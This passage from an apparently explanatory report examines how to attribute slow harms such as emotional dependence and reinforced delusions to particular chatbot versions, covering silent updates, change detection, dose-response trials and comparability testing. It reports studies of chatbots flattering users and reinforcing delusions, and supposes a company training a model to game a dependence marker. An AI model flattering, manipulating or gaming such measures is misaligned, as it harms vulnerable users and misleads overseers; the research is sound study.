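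One rater answered 29 questions about each company, using public documents and ordinary developer access, for a maximum of 37 points. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. These are the counts that matter most for exposure histories:

| What the company provides | Companies |
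|---|---|
| Version identifiers for developers | 9 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The snapshot currently behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to confirm that a reply came from the system in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

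The zero out of seven is the most serious gap for slow harms, because people are more likely to confide in a chatbot app than in a developer tool. OpenAI publishes dates for many changes to ChatGPT, so a researcher can count fourteen versions in Nadia's history. But without the snapshot identifiers, the researcher can't be sure of testing the weights Nadia used.

These scores measure disclosure, so they do not show how often companies make silent updates. A company could log every reply internally and still score zero on most of these questions. In that case, the difficulty is getting access to the records.

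Abraham and Bucknall's clearest example of an unstable name is "deepseek-chat", which covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The name alone doesn't show which release a person used, but DeepSeek published the changes, so anyone who also recorded the date could work it out.

A workplace that gets a model through another company's service should log the service as well as the model, because services can run the same model differently and withdraw it on different dates. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own developer service does not have. Lower numerical precision can change a model's answers, and Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same weights, does not. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

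Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that announcing every update would overload users, and propose announcing only changes above a set threshold. This makes sense for notices, but it is a weak reason to keep incomplete records, because nobody has to read a log until something goes wrong, and whoever sets the threshold in 2026 may not know which changes will matter in 2028. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose every change to instructions, filters, routing and reasoning budgets within a fixed period, which would give investigators the dates they need.

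### The same name, opposite results

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. They tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to someone drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. The AI model Kimi K2 played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers ran all 14 in the ChatGPT app and again through the API, the programming interface developers use. Graders scored good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing the delusion.

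In mid-August 2025, the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on a set of 14 prompts. In early October, it showed much more good behaviour than bad on the same prompts. The August results came from SpiralBench, the benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues adapted, so differences in method could explain part of the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that the methods were similar.

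The reversal in the October test may reflect an announced update rather than a silent one. OpenAI announced on 3 October that it had updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. Developers should also expect "gpt-5-chat-latest" to change, because it is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Even so, "GPT-5" is too vague a label for an exposure history. Nadia used it for five days in August 2025, and a researcher who tested the alias in October to learn how her version behaved could have concluded nearly the opposite of the truth.

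Results also differed between the app and the API. GPT-4o's bad behaviour scored 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the app, where it was also 40 times more likely to refer the user to help. GPT-5's bad behaviour scored higher in the app, but the gap was much smaller. Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, but the GPT-4o gap is large enough that API tests are a poor substitute for testing the app.

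### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can look for undisclosed changes by sending a system the same request repeatedly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test between the hypothesis that the model is the same as it was at the start and the hypothesis that it has changed. The detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

Comparing written answers takes many requests, because a chatbot words its answers differently each time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare the probabilities behind the words instead. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers.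 It does this many times in each of two periods, then calculates

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, bᵢ is the average in the second, and n is the number of tokens. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1, S is 0.2.

The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, because servers group requests differently from moment to moment and run them on different hardware. To judge whether 0.2 is more than noise, the monitor pools all the readings, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. If only 1 percent of the random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

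In tests on five small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a set of benchmark questions. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them involving models whose weights anyone can download. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

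An hourly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms per endpoint in a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This prevents most false alarms but can miss small changes. The true error rate is unknown because none of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

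The method has other limits for attributing harm. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned the necessary probabilities. The test runs on the API, so we can infer little about ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated several times in the same months, from finding no changes at OpenAI's endpoints. An alarm shows when something changed, but not whether the cause was new weights or new hardware. Sending a one-letter message is also unlikely to reveal a change in how the system treats a distressed user forty messages into a conversation.

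Detecting a change also requires measurements from before it, so monitoring that starts now can't show what happened in August 2025. Company terms may also discourage outsiders from monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing use. Monitoring, where possible, is most useful for showing when a version label should be split in two. Researchers can then run a slower audit, like that of Kirgis and colleagues, to see whether the difference matters to users.

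### Batch numbers, device identifiers and retained samples

Drug safety has a long-standing system for similar problems. Manufacturers make biological medicines from living cells, so a small change in the process can alter the product. European rules therefore call for reports of suspected side effects from these medicines to include the brand name and batch number.

In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug, replaced a stabilising ingredient in the product it sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, doctors saw more cases of a rare, severe form of anaemia among patients taking the drug, often after months of treatment. Investigators could connect the rise with the new formula because they knew which brand patients had used and when the formula had changed, though they still disagree about the exact mechanism.

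Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, with one part for the model and another for details such as the lot or serial number. For software, European rules require a new model identifier when a change affects performance, safety or intended use, while a minor revision needs only a new production number. Classifying changes by their effect would suit chatbots, because a company can alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights. Ferrario and Hatherley also describe a US approach to medical software that learns, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will control them.

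The comparison is imperfect because drug makers try to make every batch the same, while AI companies intend new versions to be different. A patient also usually gets an injection from one batch, whereas a chatbot user can use several versions in an evening. Recording all of those by hand would be impractical, but a server can log them automatically. This would also avoid a common weakness of drug reports, which often omit the batch number. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, already identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old ones available.

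Drug makers also keep samples of each batch, generally for at least a year after it expires, so a laboratory can test them if a problem appears. The nearest equivalent in AI is a preserved copy of the weights. Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

Keeping the weights does not guarantee that researchers can use them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that paying users could still chat with Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026 and developers could request access. The company has not promised this for other models, because the cost rises with each model it keeps running.

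Unlike a drug sample, preserved weights do not decay, and investigators can run them as often as they like. But a drug sample contains the whole medicine, while the weights are only one of the six layers. Anthropic's commitments do not mention system instructions, filters, routing rules or users' memories. Instructions and settings take up very little space compared with the weights, so a company could keep them alongside the weights at almost no extra cost.

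An investigator with every layer of GPT-4o from spring 2025 could replay Nadia's messages a hundred times and count how often the system agreed that her sister had acted in bad faith. This would measure the version's tendency to agree, but it would not recreate her conversation, because a different third reply would have led her to write a different fourth message. The investigator would need her transcripts to learn what she actually read.

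### How much to keep

Keeping every conversation forever would make attribution easier, but it would also give the company a permanent record of its users' quarrels, illnesses and crises. Logs that leave out the text still carry a privacy risk, because they can show that someone was online at three in the morning and that the system switched models because of distress.

Much of the necessary information contains no personal data, so a company can publish it in a register of versions with dates and hashes. The private log then has to contain only codes and counts, such as 22 replies from version 7 and 3 from version 8 on 14 March, mostly about personal matters. If this takes a kilobyte per person per day, logs for the billion people who use ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count, would total about 365 terabytes a year, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

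Daily totals don't record the order of events within a conversation, so full transcripts are still useful, but researchers can collect them from a smaller group who consent.

Companies need to keep the totals longer than the text. In the earlier hypothetical curve with a median onset of 12 months, half of the eventual cases appear more than a year after first use. A company that deleted its logs after a year would erase the record of those people's early exposure before their harm appeared. It would be reasonable to keep the totals for several years, delete the text much sooner unless the user wants it kept, and let users download their own log. Temporary chats should probably stay out of the log unless the user opts in, even though this leaves gaps where people may have discussed their most sensitive problems.

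### How wrong labels hide a difference

Suppose 1,000 people use version A and 1,000 use version B for the same length of time. The harm affects 10 of the people who use A and 20 of those who use B, so B's rate is twice as high. Now suppose the records give 30 percent of each group the wrong label. The group labelled A contains 700 people who used A and 300 who used B, so its apparent rate per 1,000 is

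0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13

The group labelled B has an apparent rate of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17. The ratio has fallen from 2.0 to 1.3, although nothing about the versions has changed.

| Wrong labels in each group | Apparent rate for A | Apparent rate for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 11 | 19 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 13 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |

When the groups are the same size and a share *e* of each has the wrong label, the apparent difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). For example, if one version harms 10 people per 1,000 and another harms 20, mislabeling 30 percent of each group shrinks the apparent difference from 10 per 1,000 to 4. To detect the difference with 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level, a study would then need about 14,500 people per group, compared with about 2,300 if the labels were right. A small study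 with poor labels could easily find no significant difference between two versions even when one is twice as harmful as the other.

Researchers who know the error rate can correct for it by dividing the apparent difference of 4 by 0.4, which gives the true difference of 10. But they have to measure the error rate rather than assume it. If it were 20 percent, the apparent rates would be 12 and 18, and a correction that assumed 30 percent would change them to 7.5 and 22.5. The corrected ratio would be 3.0, which is further from the true ratio of 2.0 than the uncorrected 1.5 is.

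Errors can also make two equally harmful versions appear different. Suppose both versions harm 15 in every 1,000 users, but 5 of the 15 people harmed by version A blame version B because they use it now. If the number of users of each version comes from accurate company records, the rates appear to be 10 and 20 per 1,000, and version B looks twice as harmful. Heavy use can cause a similar bias, because the people most at risk spend more time on the fallback model. Researchers should check the version labels against exact logs for samples of people with and without the harm, and compare the error rates in light and heavy users.

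## Deciding whether evidence about one version applies to the next

The MIT trial of emotional dependence tested GPT-4o, and ChatGPT has had eight other default models since. Anyone who cites the trial in a dispute about GPT-6 assumes the two models affect people similarly. Most evidence about slow harms will have this problem because versions change often.

An argument can be unsound even when each study it relies on is sound. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented answers because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found invented answers to more than 17 percent of queries. Reynolds proposes comparing the system, people, conditions, outcome and period wherever one piece of evidence is supposed to support the next.

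### Version, family or behaviour

The narrowest option is to study a single version. Everyone in the study has then used the same model, and investigators can test that version again later if the company has preserved the weights. But GPT-5.1 was ChatGPT's default for only 29 days, so almost nobody could have had a year of ordinary exposure to it.

A study of a model family, such as all the GPT-5 models, can run for years and covers what people actually use. But it averages over versions that may differ. If one version harms 20 users in 1,000 and its successor harms none, a study with equal use of both will find a rate of 10 in 1,000, which is wrong for both.

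Model families also don't change in a predictable direction. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared nine chatbots, including older and newer models from the same companies. An AI model played 30 types of vulnerable user, such as a person with mania who wants approval for a risky plan, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second AI model scored the replies. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average score of the nine.

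These scores are only moderately reliable. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, 27 clinicians rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the AI judge's. Clinicians often disagreed with each other, and their ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, so the judge did about as well as a single clinician could.

Researchers can also study a behaviour that versions share in different amounts, such as flattery. They measure how much of it each version shows, estimate how harm depends on the amount, and use the result to predict the effect of a version that nobody has studied:

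effect of version v = f(dᵥ)

Here dᵥ is the version's dose of the behaviour and f is the dose-response curve. This could help divide the 8 points that the imaginary office workers lost on a writing test among the five versions they had used. Suppose they used each version for the same time, the doses were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the loss was proportional to the dose. The doses add up to 10, so each unit accounts for 0.8 points and the last version for 2.4. This leaves the researchers with one unknown instead of five, but it assumes that they chose the behaviour that causes the harm and that the curve holds for every version.

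### A trial that controlled the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful experiment of this kind, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, which it might do by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

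new activations = old activations + λ × v

The vector is v, and λ (lambda) sets how much of it is added. To find v, Kirk and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages, one relationship-seeking and one distant. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. At λ = 0, the model behaves as Meta released it.

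Written instructions can also make a model warmer or colder, but users can persuade it to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as steering grew stronger, with little loss of coherence.

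In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses between −1 and 1, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Participants became more attached even as this appeal faded. Separation distress, meaning sadness that the week's conversations were over, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster at higher doses. Over the month, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions.

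Most of the increase in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The increase may therefore reflect how people react to losing a chatbot more than a steady build-up of dependence. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A single session made no clear difference a month later. This suggests repeated use matters, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

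Over the month, about 23 percent of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder when the conversations ended. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person showed this pattern. The classification counts any rise or fall, however small, so these people did not necessarily have a clinical problem.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the chatbot may have seemed overbearing. A company that toned down an extremely effusive model might therefore make users more attached to it.

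To relate these doses to real products, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models' replies to 100 test messages for relationship-seeking. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, and their scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39), slightly over halfway from ordinary Llama to the dose with the strongest attachment.

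### Carrying the result to a commercial model

It would be easy to read the curve at 0.28 and treat the result as the effect of a typical 2025 chatbot. That step depends on all of these assumptions:

| What has to match | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| System | Models with the same score affect people in the same way | One may get its score by joking, another by claiming to have feelings |
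| Other behaviours | Anything else that changed with the dose in Llama is the same in the commercial model | Llama's sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5 |
| Scoring | Single replies to test messages reflect long chats in the app | GPT-4o behaved differently in the app and the API |
| Curve | The fitted curve is accurate between the tested doses | No participant received a dose of 0.28 |
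| People and conditions | Users resemble paid volunteers who chat for 5 to 10 minutes | The heaviest users choose to chat for much longer |
| History | Earlier versions do not alter the effect of the current one | Each participant had one dose for the whole month, while Nadia used many versions |
| Outcome | Separation distress leads to lasting harm | Health did not measurably worsen in four weeks |
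| Period | The effect continues after week four | The gap in appeal shrank by 62 percent within the month |

The link between warmth and sycophancy is perhaps the most serious problem. A company could keep its chatbot warm while training it to agree less. If agreement caused most of the attachment in the trial, the curve would overstate the new model's effect. An experiment with two steering vectors, one for warmth and one for agreement, could separate their effects.

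Someone assessing a particular version would also need that version's own score, since the median is a poor guide to any one model. GPT-6 was not among the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues scored, because it came out later. Their trial is good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour can increase attachment, so it is relevant to any chatbot that behaves this way, but it doesn't measure how much attachment GPT-6 causes.

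### Comparing behaviour across generations

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, many users complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with ten user messages each, on subjects from losing a job to suicidal thoughts. Every model went through each conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

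| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy and the overall score did not differ significantly between the older and newer models. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. These changes largely cancelled out, so neither was visible in the overall score.

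Averaging over a whole conversation can hide differences too. In one script, a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

This study has clear weaknesses. The first author's company makes the judging software, and no clinicians checked its scores. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 that Nadia tried in August 2025. Because the scripted user sends the same messages whatever the model replies, the test cannot show whether one version makes people want to keep talking.

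### What OpenAI's own tests show

OpenAI tests directly for emotional reliance, its term for unhealthy attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT. The score measures how often the model's replies to difficult conversations comply with the company's policy. The table combines results from three system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models: *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the card for GPT-5.2.

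| Version | GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 addendum, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.976 | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 0.812 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | – | 0.955 |

The largest change happened while the model's name stayed the same. In the October 2025 results, 49 percent of the August version's replies broke the policy, compared with 2 percent of replies from the update seven weeks later. This fits the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found over the same period.

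When scores are close to 1, failure rates show changes more clearly. From the October update to GPT-5.1 Instant, the score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, which means the failure rate rose about fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise is due to chance.

The August version also has two different scores, 0.507 and 0.688. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change, but did not explain this difference. Comparing 0.507 from the first document with GPT-5.1's 0.945 from the second would mix a change in the model with a possible change in the test.

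A newer version can do worse on a test but better in real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the test but better in early measurements of live conversations, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. The test consists mostly of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so it is closer to the worst case than to everyday use.

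Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced a new kind of test in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that this test counts every reply instead of only the last one, and that models had reached the top of some older tests. The new test is a better way to study dependence, but it interrupts the series of comparable scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its new scores with those in earlier cards.

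A company that changes a test could run the old and new tests on both the old and new models to find out how much of any change in score came from the test. But even a continuous series of scores would only measure compliance with policy. As Li and colleagues argue, a hundred acceptable replies can still add up to a harmful pattern.

### Early markers of late harm

Unlike a behaviour score, which describes the model, an early marker describes a change in the user. For example, a person's dependence score after four weeks might predict whether they will have a lasting problem after a year. If it did so reliably, researchers could assess a version while people were still using it.

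In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions for such a substitute. Let T be the version a person used, S the marker and Y the late harm. The version must affect both the marker and the harm, and the marker must predict the harm. In addition, once we know the marker, knowing the version must add nothing:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For the dependence scale to work as a marker of later harm across versions, two people who both score 2 at week four must have the same risk at month twelve, even if one used version A and the other version B. This is the hardest condition to meet, because a version can also cause harm in ways the scale does not capture.

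In a well-known medical example of this failure, two drugs improved a marker but made the outcome worse. Doctors used to give encainide and flecainide to some heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. In a later large randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

Enjoyment would be a poor marker of dependence on a chatbot, since Kirk and colleagues found that enjoyment fell as separation distress rose. Separation distress seems more promising, but nobody knows how well it predicts harm a year later.

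Because one marker rarely captures the whole effect, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). The method needs one group that researchers have followed for a long time, and a second group in a short experiment. Suppose a year-long study of people who used older versions gives this rule, with both markers measured at week four:

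risk at month 12, in percent = 1 + 4 × (dependence score − 1) + 2 × (weekly hours with other people lost)

Researchers then randomly assign new users to version A or B for four weeks. Afterward, users of A have an average score of 1.5 and spend half an hour less a week with other people than they did before. Users of B average 1.7 and spend an hour less. The rule predicts a risk of 4 percent for A and 5.8 percent for B, or 18 more cases per 1,000 people among users of B, about eleven months before anyone could count them.

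Athey and colleagues tried their method on a job-training programme in California. Using people's employment in the first six quarters, they accurately estimated the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

The method assumes that the markers capture the whole effect and that they predict the outcome equally well in both groups. A new chatbot version could break either assumption. If B remembers far more about its users, they may find B harder to give up, and a score of 1.7 could mean a higher risk than with older versions. In Strömberg and colleagues' study of Chinese students, the loss shrank over about two years, so a rule based on the earlier students might have overestimated the harm to later ones.

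A company can also make a marker useless by training its model to improve scores on that marker. If the model keeps reminding people that it is only a program, they may report less dependence while spending just as many evenings with it. Hours spent with other people and scores on writing tests taken without AI are safer markers, because they are difficult to improve without reducing the harm itself.

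None of the chatbot studies discussed so far meets Prentice's conditions, including the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, which was not randomised. For now, worse results on a marker are a good reason to keep studying a version, but better results are only weak evidence that it is safe.

### The low-tar mistake

Cigarettes show how a product can improve on a standard test without becoming much safer. The American test used a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Machine-measured tar from the average American cigarette fell from nearly 40 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

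Manufacturers achieved part of this reduction by making tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. But unlike smoking machines, people took bigger and more frequent puffs to get their usual nicotine, and often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had substantially reduced disease. Many smokers had switched to "light" brands instead of quitting.

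Chatbot users might compensate in a similar way. Suppose 10 percent of a version's replies are flattering and someone receives 200 replies a week, 20 of them flattering. An update lowers the rate to 5 percent, but the person misses the reassurance and asks for it more often, so they now receive 400 replies a week. They still get 20 flattering replies a week, even though the test shows that the rate has halved.

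The tests described above would miss this. Keeman and Keeman's scripted user always sends ten messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users react to the replies, but their conversations also end within ten turns. Even the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had sessions of 5 to 10 minutes at every dose. People can also compensate by switching models or choosing a warmer personality in the settings. Nadia went back to GPT-4o after five days with GPT-5.

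The comparison with smoking may be too pessimistic. Nicotine addiction drives smokers to compensate, but there is no good evidence that chatbot users seek a steady amount of reassurance. If a model flatters them less, they might use it less. To find out, researchers have to let people use each version as much as they like and measure both the behaviour and the amount of use.

### Comparability testing for a model update

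Makers of biological medicines regularly face a similar problem when they change the manufacturing process and need to know whether the evidence from earlier trials still applies. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies, has had a guideline on this, Q5E, since 2004.

Under Q5E, the old and new products must be highly similar but need not be identical. Existing knowledge must also give good reason to expect that any differences will not make the medicine less safe or effective. The manufacturer first compares the products' structure, purity and biological activity in the laboratory. If these match, and the manufacturer understands how they affect patients, the laboratory comparison may be enough. Otherwise, the manufacturer may need animal studies or clinical trials.

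By this standard, laboratory tests alone would rarely be enough for a chatbot, because researchers know so little about how behaviour scores relate to slow harms. An update would usually need some evidence from users as well.

Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are similar, since a small, noisy study may miss even a large difference. The usual method is to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls within that margin. The table applies a margin of half a point to the averages and standard deviations that Keeman and Keeman published, treating each model's 70 conversations as independent.

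| Score | GPT-5-mini minus GPT-4o | 90% confidence interval | Within half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.10 | −0.09 to +0.29 | Yes |
| Recognising a crisis | +0.79 | +0.30 to +1.28 | No |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | −0.42 | −0.79 to −0.05 | No |

By this margin, the two models are comparable in empathy, at least as this judge measures it, but not in the other two respects, even though one of those changes is an improvement. Comparability therefore has to be assessed separately for each harm, because one overall verdict on an update would be misleading.

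An equivalent procedure for model updates could have four steps:

| Step | What the company does | When older evidence still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the change | List which layers changed and which harms they could affect | The change has no plausible link to the harm |
| 2. Compare behaviour | Run the same tests on both versions in the app, with memory on and with different types of user | Every relevant score is within its margin for each type of user |
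| 3. Compare users | Randomly assign consenting users to either version for at least four weeks, with no limit on use | Time spent and early markers are within their margins |
| 4. Follow up | Track some users of each version for a year | The markers predict late harm equally well for both versions |

Some updates would need only the first step. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-4o new instructions about generating images, which seem unlikely to affect dependence. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 would fail the second step because the model's emotional-reliance score nearly doubled.

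The third step is practical for a large company. OpenAI already measured emotional reliance when it gave different users different versions before launching GPT-5.1. Suppose a company decides that a difference of 0.1 on the five-point dependence scale is too small to matter. If scores varied as much as they did in the MIT trial, the company would need about 910 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of showing that two equally harmful versions are comparable.

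If an update passes the tests for a particular harm, evidence about the old version can reasonably be applied to the new one while the follow-up continues. If it fails because a known behaviour increased or decreased, a dose-response curve may give a rough estimate of the new effect. If it fails for reasons nobody understands, the older studies can still show that chatbots are able to cause the harm, but not how often the new version does. These tests would be useful whether the company has to prove that a new version is similar or someone else has to prove that it differs.

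A company should compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one. Nadia used at least fourteen versions, so she went through at least thirteen updates. If each update raised the average dependence score by 0.05, every one would be within the margin of 0.1, but thirteen together would raise the score by 0.65, almost one standard deviation in the MIT trial.

Comparability tests also tend to miss rare harms. The anaemia linked to Eprex affected far fewer than one patient in a thousand each year, so a trial with a few hundred patients would probably have missed it. Likewise, if a new version caused severe delusions in one user in 10,000, a group of 910 people would have about a 9 percent chance of including at least one case.

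## Designing studies that continue through version changes

Companies replace versions so often that a long study has to keep working while the product changes. Its design determines whether researchers can separate one version's effects from another's.

| Design | Who the researchers compare | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort with rolling enrolment | People who started using AI on different dates | Whether harm depends on length of use or on particular versions |
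| Trial of access or behaviour | People randomly assigned to AI or no AI, or to more or less of a behaviour | Whether AI use, or the behaviour, causes the harm |
| Randomised delay of an update | People who get the update now or some months later | What extra time on the old version does, including effects that appear later |
| Before and after a release | The same population on either side of a date | Fast effects of the change |
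| Study of a retirement | People before and after they lose a version | Effects of the loss |

### Enrolling people over time

If everyone in a study starts using AI on the same day, length of use, calendar date and version history all change together, so the imaginary trial of office workers could not show how much of the 8-point loss on a writing test came from each of the five versions. Rolling enrolment means recruiting a new group every few months, so that people reach the same length of use after using different versions.

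Suppose researchers recruit a new group of office workers each time the version changes, and test all five groups on the last day of version 5.

| Group | Versions used | Points lost by the end of version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Group 1 lost 4 points more than group 2, but one round of tests cannot show why. Version 1 may have caused the extra loss, since only group 1 used it. Group 1 has also used AI for longer than anyone else, and the damage may speed up in the fifth period of use whatever the version.

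Another round of measurement at the end of version 6 can distinguish between these explanations, because group 2 will by then have used AI for five periods without ever using version 1. If group 2's loss has risen to 8 while the newer groups have lost only a little more, length of use explains the result. If group 2's loss has reached only 5, version 1 is more likely the cause. If every group's loss has risen by 4, something happened during version 6.

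This reasoning holds only if the groups were alike when they started. People who first tried ChatGPT in 2023 were probably more interested in technology than those who first try it in 2026, so each group needs its own baseline test.

### How a mobile-phone study handled changing networks

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem when new generations of mobile phones appeared during a study of the phones' health effects. The Cohort Study of Mobile Phone Use and Health (COSMOS) recruited people in waves, starting in Denmark in 2007 and reaching France in 2017 and 2019, according to *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort*.

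*Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) followed 264,574 participants from five countries for a median of seven years and found no link between total hours of calls and brain tumours. For glioma, the most common tumour in the study, each extra 100 hours multiplied the risk by 1.00 (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.02). But only 149 people developed a glioma, and the interval for the heaviest tenth of users ran from 0.62 to 1.86, so the study cannot rule out a moderate increase in that group. Moskowitz, Frank and colleagues called the study methodologically flawed in a published comment, *COSMOS*, and the study team replied in print.

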